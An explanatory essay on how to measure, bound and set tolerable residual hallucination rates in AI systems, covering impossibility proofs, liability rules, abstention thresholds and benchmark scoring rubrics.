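# Setting tolerable error rates for AI systems that sometimes hallucinate

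## What a residual error rate is and what it means to tolerate one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write false statements. A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible and comes with no sign of doubt, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Developers have made hallucinations rarer, but no known method removes them entirely without also making the model withhold some answers. Lawyers, doctors and companies use the models anyway, so they accept some rate of error, whether or not anyone has chosen that rate. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after all the safeguards in use have been applied. Tolerating one means deciding how large that share may be in a particular use, who must look for the errors, and who bears the consequences of those that are missed.

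Take a legal brief in which an AI model supplied all 30 citations. Suppose each citation has a 1% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that the brief cites at least one case that does not exist. If the rate per citation falls to 0.1%, the chance for the brief falls to about 3%. A firm that files 200 such briefs a year faces these odds:

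| Chance that a citation is fabricated | Chance of at least one in a brief | Expected fabrications in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 60 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 45% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the middle row as 99.9% accuracy, but the firm would still put about six invented cases a year in front of judges. A check that catches nine in ten fabrications would move the firm from the first row to the second, cutting the fabrication rate from 1% to 0.1%. The 0.1% that remains is the residual rate. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing business AI, points out that any detector that misses some errors will pass unsupported answers once the volume is large enough.

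### Denominators

Every residual error rate is measured per unit, such as per claim, per answer, per document, or per year of use. Converting a rate from one unit to another can depend on whether errors occur independently, and real ones often do not. If each of the 30 citations in a brief has a 1% chance of being fabricated, the expected number of fabrications is 0.3 whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance of at least one fabrication could be anywhere from 1%, if the citations are always either all fabricated or all real, to 30%, if no brief ever contains more than one fabrication.

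İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked 9,012 references in 50 survey papers on language models and found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers and the rest were in two others, whereas random scatter would have spread them over about eleven papers. An audit of biomedical journals found a paper with 18 fakes among its 30 references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer documents are bad but each is much worse. It also helps checkers, since one fake is a good reason to distrust the rest of the list. It is unsettled how general this clustering is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that the growth in untraceable references came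 mostly from papers with a small share of them, which they take as evidence against a "few bad apples" explanation.

Test scores have a different denominator problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, however, is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Both figures are correct, but they use different denominators. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the measure as wrong answers divided by total answers, and gave an older model 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which cannot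 both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%.

*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines the hallucination rate of a model M as the expected value of H(M, x), where x is an input drawn from some distribution and H is 1 if the output contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. The rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as the model, so a rate measured on general trivia is of little use to a tax lawyer. This definition also counts an output with one false sentence the same as an output with ten.

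### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In its example, a chatbot asked for the title of a researcher's dissertation gave three different titles, all wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also requires the statement to be confident, meaning only that its wording expresses no doubt. An answer such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1987" may be wrong, but the reader knows to check it. Only 35% of the papers in the 2026 audit define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In the accompanying survey of 24 authors, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said they had done so in their own work.

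Several other failures could spoil the same brief:

- An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as a later decision that overruled the cited case.
- A misquotation alters the words of a passage that exists. (An invented passage is a fabrication, even when the case is real.)
- A misreading cites a real case for something the court did not decide.
- An ordinary error is one that shows itself or has a familiar cause: a garbled line, a transposed page number.

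These categories overlap, since a misreading is also a plausible falsehood and many researchers count it as a hallucination. Gumaan calls output that contradicts its source an "intrinsic" hallucination and output that adds something the source does not support an "extrinsic" one. Separating misreadings is still useful because they need a different check. A database search exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument. Zhao and colleagues consider misused real sources both more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Some fabrications mix real and invented details. Nine of the thirteen that İlter found were what he calls chimeric references, which attach the subject of a real work to invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking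 up the identifier would have confirmed them.

Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations, because a system can hallucinate less by writing less. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes one trial of AI-drafted clinical notes in which 18% of 356 notes had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations. A limit on hallucinations alone would not have covered the more common error.

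The definition of an error can change a measured rate more than any improvement in the models. Zhao and colleagues count the rise in untraceable titles above the level before language models came into use. They estimate this rise at 0.27% of references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. The journal audit that HealthDay reported found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains that this audit flagged a reference only if its identifier failed to match the cited details and its title was missing from the major databases. This narrower test probably accounts for much of the gap. Measurement errors can distort a rate even more. The first version of İlter's audit reported that 17% of citations led nowhere, but nearly all of that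 figure came from software that misread PDF files.

### From error rate to risk

Two systems with the same residual error rate can do very different amounts of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid or limit the damage. In the brief, a fake case added to support an undisputed point causes embarrassment, but if it is the only authority for the client's main argument, the client may lose.

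Hallucinations differ from the failures of older machines most in how hard they are to detect. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration show a CT scan that an AI model reconstructed from reduced data. It contains two loops of bowel that the patient did not have, and the error became evident only when the scan was compared with one made from the full data. A conventional reconstruction with too little data produces streaks, which a radiologist recognises at once. Granstedt and colleagues argue that a device with fewer harmful errors could therefore leave patients worse off, if the remaining errors are plausible enough to get past the clinician. Their argument rests on a schematic diagram, not a finding about patients, but it is enough to show that we can't assume a lower error rate always means a safer system. Plausibility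 also depends on the reader, since an answer that convinces a patient may look absurd to a doctor.

In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant Cook reduces all this to two factors, how serious an error would be and how much effort it takes to check the output. Image generation is low on both, because users can tell at a glance whether the picture will do. The worrying uses are those where errors are serious and checking is difficult. By that measure, the invented citation, though notorious, is one of the easier cases.

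### Three separate questions

How low the rate can go is a technical question. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, treats them as a permanent property of how models generate text, which has to be governed because it will not go away. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because abstaining reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. A model that answered nothing would have an error rate of zero. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99%, getting 24% of the whole set right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48%, getting 22% of the whole set right and 26% wrong. Mathematical proofs show that training can reduce hallucinations only so far, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions.

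Some errors are also much easier to remove than others. Kim and colleagues ask a question again in about ten equivalent wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact, and simple changes to the prompt or settings can often fix the error. If none does, fixing the error probably requires new information or retraining.

How low the rate should be is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. A rate of 0.1% might be too high for drug doses even if no one can do better, while 5% might be acceptable for brainstorming even if it would be easy to improve on. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and adds that standard-setters should revisit the level when better technology becomes affordable. NIST, the US standards agency, does not prescribe a level in its AI risk framework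 and leaves it to depend on context and use.

Institutions can choose who bears the losses from fabrications that get through. If no rule assigns those losses, they usually fall on the person who relied on the fabrication. People often answer questions about who bears the losses with facts about the technology. For example, a company might respond to a customer's complaint by saying that all AI makes mistakes, when the customer was asking who would cover the loss.

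### Four levers

One of the four main ways institutions can act on an error rate is to require abstention, so that the system answers only above a confidence threshold, the probability of being right at which an answer is worth the risk. The system then produces errors at a lower rate but answers fewer questions. For the brief, this would mean a tool that returns 22 citations and reports that it has no reliable authority for the other eight points.

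A verification duty is a legal or professional obligation to check AI output before relying on it or submitting it. Its value depends on what the check can catch and how carefully people do it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes careful checking less likely. General-purpose review is a poor substitute for a check aimed at the specific error. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint archive, whose screening was never meant to audit reference lists.

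They can assign liability, so that a named party pays when an error does harm. This compensates the victim and, though it removes no errors by itself, gives that party a reason to choose the right amount of abstention and checking. That incentive is useful where a regulator knows less about the system than its operator does.

Whoever sets the tolerable error rate can instead forbid the use. Granstedt and colleagues come close to this for one task, generating CT images from PET scans, where they call the use of generative models "not advisable". The two machines measure such different things that a PET scan does not determine the correct CT image, so a model is certain to invent some of what it shows.

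The list leaves out warnings because ISO/IEC ranks information for users last among safety measures, after safe design and protective devices, and says that it must not replace them. Courts and tribunals seem to reason similarly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews several of their decisions and concludes that responsibility depends on how an organisation verified its output, and that disclosing the possibility of error did not remove that responsibility.

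### Legal terms

The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in a given role. For the lawyer with the brief, it is what a reasonably careful lawyer would have done before filing. Under fault-based liability, usually negligence, people must pay for harm only if they fell below that standard. Under strict liability, they must pay even without proof of carelessness.

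The choice between fault-based and strict liability decides who bears the loss from residual errors. Suppose a lawyer checks every citation as carefully as the standard requires, but one fabrication in a thousand survives and a client loses money because of it. Under fault-based liability, the lawyer owes nothing and the client bears the loss. Under strict liability, the lawyer would bear it, and could insure against it or include it in the fee. Fault-based liability therefore implies a tolerable error rate, which is the rate that remains after reasonable care, even though no court has to state it as a number.

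A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine or a suspension, that a court or professional body imposes for breaking a rule. Unlike liability, it does not require anyone to have suffered a loss. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fabricated citations famous, paid a penalty for misleading the court.

The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it in front of users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Safety engineers have long made a similar distinction. Electropedia (2013), the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user's. An AI system also has at least two residual error rates: the model's rate when the developer releases it, and the rate that reaches the public after the deployer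 has added filters and reviewers. The developer can measure the first on test questions. The second depends on who uses the system and what they ask, and often only the deployer can measure it.

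## What the impossibility proofs show

The claim that language models will always hallucinate rests on proofs from statistics and from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can work out. The statistical proofs set a minimum error rate for facts that are rare in the training data. The computability proofs show that every program fails on some questions. The assumptions behind the proofs determine how much either result matters for a chatbot that can search the web or decline to answer.

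### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model can repeat such a fact if its training data contained it. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish the true lunch from thousands of equally plausible ones. The argument does not cover facts that follow rules, such as 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule.

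The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, so that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group statements the model produces with similar probability and compare each group's share of the model's output with its share of real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which pushes the model towards calibration.

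Some facts never make it into the training data. The missing mass is the share of future mentions that will concern those facts. Nobody can observe it, but the statisticians' standard estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by the total number of mentions. Suppose the data contain 100 mentions of birthdays: 20 people appear once each, and eight people appear ten times each. The estimate is 20%. If you removed one mention at random, you would have a 20% chance of removing a birthday that the rest of the data lacks, so it is reasonable to expect that the next mention will be new about 20% of the time. (Of the 28 people, 71% appear only once, but the denominator is mentions, not people.)

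A calibrated model has to give unseen statements, taken together, at least roughly the probability that they have in real text. It cannot pick out the true ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version holds with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of mentions that are one-offs − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

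Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that every document is true and contains at most one fact, that the model gets no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that nobody mentions again, a calibrated model would make up about half of its own lunch posts. The formula gives no useful lower bound for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so it subtracts 300/364, or 82%.

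Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because a published article usually appears many times, on its author's web page, in indexes and in other people's reference lists. They suspect other causes, such as models too small to store everything. The theorem therefore probably does not make fabricated cases in legal briefs inevitable, though an obscure ruling that appears in a single docket might be different.

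The lower bound on the hallucination rate falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of miscalibration. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would be miscalibrated by about the missing mass. Developers already train models after pretraining to be more helpful and accurate, which in GPT-4's case reduced hallucinations and worsened calibration. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

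Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would show twice that slope, but miscalibration rose too. They then fine-tuned T5-Small, an older language model, on invented biographies and deliberately worsened its calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving without the intervention. On two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The experiments support the direction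 of the theorem but give no coefficient that can be applied to a current model. Miao and Kearns say that theirs varied a good deal between models.

### Judging a statement and producing one

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". Its main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

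The proof uses an imaginary test. Half of its items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in real text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The test applies to any language model, because every language model assigns a probability to each statement. If there are E possible errors, the model counts as labelling a statement valid when it assigns that statement a probability above 1/E. It can then go wrong by labelling an error valid or by failing to label a true statement valid.

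- It labels an error valid. That error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, so it weighs at least twice as much in the model's output as in the test.
- It labels a true statement invalid. Say such statements make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. A calibrated model spends about b of its output on statements below the threshold. True ones can fill only a little of that space, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. Errors fill the rest.

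Adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The V/E term is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The δ term measures miscalibration at the single threshold 1/E: it is the gap between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of real text does. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining should have already made it small.

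We can check the bound using a person whose birthday never appeared in training. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The minimum error rate is therefore 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. Blind guessing is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

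In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That floor is approximate, because the full theorem subtracts 2/364 (about half a percentage point), δ, and a sampling term that depends on the number of training examples. With a million examples, the sampling term is about 12 points and the floor falls below 8%. With 100 million, the term is 1.5 points and the floor is 18%. Putting "I don't know" into the training data does not eliminate these errors. If writers would have given a date nine times in ten, a calibrated model gives one about as often, whether or not it has learned the correct date.

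A model can also fail the test because it is badly built for the task. The classic trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. This part of the theory assumes that the model must answer, but not that it is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poorly suited model may be one reason for invented references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

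The lower bound on the hallucination rate applies to the pretrained model. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated because it should not hallucinate. They attribute much of the hallucination that persists after pretraining to benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Correct answers built to differ from the model's

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion by a different route. It assumes that every question has one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination. The proof applies to any list of models that a computer program could write out, including each model at every stage of its training. All existing language models fit on such a list. With the models and all possible questions numbered, the paper defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output,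 the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the outputs of all models 1 through n, every model is wrong infinitely often.

This result applies to any architecture, prompt or amount of training data, because the proof doesn't depend on them. But it also applies to any computer program that always gives an output, so it is no more a reason to distrust language models than to distrust a spreadsheet. The proof also defines the "correct" answers as ones the models did not output, whereas a real fact, such as whether a court decided a particular case, does not depend on a chatbot's output.

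Xu and colleagues also name tasks whose answers are fixed in advance. No program can decide, for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other, so a model that must always answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. But they concede that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that the theorem about individual models does not apply to one that draws on outside knowledge, such as a database.

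### Error against coverage

When a system is allowed to abstain, there is a limit on how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) derives this limit for yes-or-no questions.

Under a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. If a program answered yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, and gave any output, including "abstain", on the rest, the statements that received a yes would form a set that a computer could recognise, containing every provable statement and no refutable one. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. A program that always responds and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that do have a proof or a disproof. There must be infinitely many of these, because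 otherwise a programmer could add the missing answers by hand. Searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time does not solve the problem. The search finds one whenever one exists, but it runs forever on the remaining statements, and there is no general rule for when to stop it.

The obstacle disappears in any domain where an algorithm can settle every question. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is one such domain in principle, but Xu and colleagues still list it as prone to hallucination because the time needed to settle a statement grows so fast with its length. Imamura does not estimate how often real systems err.

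The same tradeoff is easier to see with everyday facts. Suppose 80% of users' questions are about birthdays a model has learned and 20% are about birthdays it hasn't. If the model answers every question, it gets about 20% wrong, because a guessed birthday is almost certainly wrong. If it declines the unfamiliar questions, it answers 80% and gets none wrong. This assumes that the model can perfectly separate what it has learned from what it is guessing, which none of these theorems guarantees.

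OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It argues convincingly that recognising a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in the language, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

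### Existence and rate

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on without end. If the model is wrong on every question after the twentieth, users get a wrong answer less than once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that even where Xu and colleagues' theorem applies, some training procedure brings the probability of error as close to zero as anyone wants, given enough good data.

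Suzuki and colleagues admit that "enough" data can be a huge amount. Their proof uses a program that memorises every training example and returns a blank for anything else. The guarantee has to cover any possible pattern of questions, and there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. They also assume that the training answers are all acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. They do not recommend the memoriser, but use it to show that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

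Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's result aside as dealing with training data that differ from the real world. That seems wrong, since Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the real distribution. The two results differ mainly in how much data they allow. In a fixed world, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and Suzuki and colleagues let the sample grow without limit. The missing mass may not shrink this way in real collections. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many of them a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets.

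Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate whether a model hallucinates from how often it does, using Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. A model trained on true data cannot hallucinate if it never innovates, but any model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Most unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads its new statements widely produces mostly false ones. If it concentrates on a few, nothing makes those few likely to be true. The hallucination rate is also high. With a million unseen statements for every fact, a model that innovates 10% of the time hallucinates at least 9.999% of the time, with 99% confidence.

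Kalai and Vempala needed to assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency to keep their floor from vanishing as the training data grow. Das and Srivastava don't need this assumption, but when they express their floor in terms of the missing mass, they have to divide by roughly the number of facts in the world. With a missing mass of 20% and a million facts, the floor is 0.00002%, before any deduction for miscalibration. A floor this low shows that some hallucination exists but gives almost no information about how much.

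The framework also leaves out much ordinary writing. It treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so a model gets no credit for working out a new sum correctly. In a small test on customer reviews, Das and Srivastava found that innovation and hallucination rates stayed close together, but the test checked only whether a generated text could pass as a review. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps innovating.

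### From "cannot eliminate" to "must tolerate"

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, relies more on philosophy than on proof. He criticises the diagonal argument, which is by a different Xu, because real inputs and outputs have limited length, making the number of possible questions finite, and because "I don't know" should not count as an error. He separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, makes the second kind of error when it expects to be fed on the morning of its slaughter. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, but he argues that false generalisation is unavoidable in an open world, where the future need not resemble the past.

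Bowen Xu argues that abstention does not solve the problem, because a system that declines everything outside its records is just a database. Someone who has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. Training a second model to detect errors does not help either, in Xu's view, because the detector must also generalise. Xu concludes that people should treat hallucination as a structural feature "to be tolerated".

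The open-world argument's premise, that anything that generalises will sometimes be wrong, is hard to dispute. But a wrong generalisation is a hallucination, as the term is used here, only if the system gives no sign of doubt, and the argument doesn't show that a system can't express doubt. It also doesn't establish an error rate.

Even if hallucinations cannot be eliminated, it also doesn't follow that people must tolerate them. The proofs rule out only an error rate of exactly zero, so the rate could still be one in ten or one in ten billion. They also apply to a model's raw output, not to the errors that remain after checking. A lawyer who finds and deletes a fabricated case, for example, has not tolerated it. People can also decline to use a system whose errors they find unacceptable. The conclusion that they must tolerate the errors requires a further premise, that the benefits of using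 the system outweigh the harm, which no theorem about computation can establish.

The proofs do show that no system can answer every question correctly, without abstaining, on subjects full of one-off facts or undecidable problems. A regulator or customer who demands this has in effect banned the use. The proofs help developers less than they might hope, because showing that some errors are unavoidable doesn't show that any particular error was. If a company's chatbot makes up details of a well-documented case, the company can't blame the missing mass, which covers only facts absent from the training data.

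### No figure for a product that searches

The theorems assume quite different things.

| Result | Abstention | Calibration | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Not considered | Floor drops by the full miscalibration | Finite, error-free sample of patternless facts |
| Kalai and colleagues | Allowed, and counts as valid | Floor drops by δ, measured at one threshold | Finite and error-free; may include "I don't know" |
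| Xu and colleagues | Model must eventually answer unseen questions | Not needed | Any finite number of correct examples, with no outside source |
| Imamura | Allowed | Not needed | Plays no part |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Allowed where it is an acceptable answer | Not needed | Error-free, matched to real use, and as large as necessary |
| Das and Srivastava | Not considered | Not needed for the floor based on innovation | Error-free, with no clue to which unseen statements are true |

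In an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, OpenAI described its analysis as covering models that reason or search. The inequality does cover such models, since it holds for any distribution of responses. But to calculate a floor on a product's error rate, someone would have to measure how often the finished system misjudges valid and invalid statements, and how large δ is after all the later training. If the system misjudged 5% of statements and δ were 0.15, the floor would be 10% minus 15%, which is negative and so sets no minimum. These measurements also require a large set of statements that people have already marked as true or false, and those people could instead mark the product's own answers and count the errors directly.

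The version based on one-off facts is no easier to apply. Outsiders rarely have the training data, and the share of one-off facts depends on what counts as a single fact. Users' questions may also be far more obscure or far more ordinary than the training text.

The theorems also don't account for search. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whose only trace is an online obituary that the model never saw in training. Without search, the model has to guess or abstain. With search, the answer depends on whether the model finds the obituary, whether the obituary is about the right person and has the right date, and whether the model copies the date correctly. Another limitation is that every theorem gives either a worst case or a minimum error rate, except Suzuki and colleagues' result, which needs data that nobody has. A minimum of 5% would rule out a promised rate of 1%, but the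 true rate could still be 50% or higher, and someone deciding whether a product is safe enough needs to know how high it might be.

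## Calculating when an AI should answer and when a person should check

Suppose a right answer earns one point, saying "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. A system that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. That beats silence only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table lists t for several penalties, along with the expected score for a system that answers when it is 80% sure.

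| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1 |
| 99 | 99% | −19 |

Two people could agree that a system has an 80% chance of being right and still disagree about whether it should answer, because one sets L at 3 and the other at 9. Choosing L is a value judgement about how bad an error is compared with how good a right answer is. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Rearranging the formula gives L = t/(1 − t), so a hospital that demands 95% confidence is implicitly treating an error as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good.

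Not answering can also do harm, since someone dealing with a chemical spill at night may have nobody else to ask. If not answering carries a penalty of S points, the threshold falls to (L − S)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and S = 2, it drops from 90% to 70%.

The threshold applies to each answer, while a residual error rate is an average over many answers. Suppose a tool with a 90% threshold gives half its answers at 91% confidence and the rest at 99%. If those probabilities are accurate, 5% of its answers are wrong, not 10%. A manager who asked only for an average error rate of 10% would let the tool add some answers at 60% confidence, because the safer answers would keep the average within the limit.

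### Stating the penalty in the question

Most benchmarks set L at zero, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the test instructions. A rubric might give abstaining 75% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

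They tried this in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains.

Without any stated penalty, this consistency check removed many errors but also some right answers. (The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting each model's score at a penalty of 1 from its accuracy, so they may be a point out.)

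| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would give lower scores to all four models for using the check, even though the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by two thirds. Under an open rubric with a stated penalty of 1, the check instead raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other two models' scores by smaller amounts. With a stated penalty of zero, the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining, and all four still scored slightly higher.

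At penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. To score above zero at a penalty of 9, a model needs more than nine right answers for every wrong one.

Open rubrics also separate what a model knows from how readily it guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to always guess. In a side test, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, because it abstained far less often. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%.

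Kalai and colleagues ran every model on its default settings and don't present the results as a controlled comparison between models. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that does well with open rubrics may therefore still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Newer models and stated penalties

The best models can now score higher by answering than by declining every question, even at higher penalties for wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2's answers (79% right and about 12% wrong) would score 43 at a penalty of 3 and −29 at a penalty of 9, and would break even at about 6.6. A model told of a higher penalty might decline more questions and score better. When the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero at a penalty of 1, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini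 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 at that penalty, and the rise from 13 understates the improvement because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the same test. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers only 4% incorrectly. At a penalty of 9, it would score higher than a model that never answers if it got more than about 27% of all questions right. At a penalty of 99, it would need to get about 80% right.

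It is less clear whether models respond to a stated penalty at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points per error. The models almost never abstained, even at 100 points, and as the penalty rose their expected scores soon fell below what they would have scored by abstaining on every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that frontier models rarely abstained under extreme penalties. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did adjust, possibly because SimpleQA covers obscure facts that models often detect that they lack.

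A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily following the threshold either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

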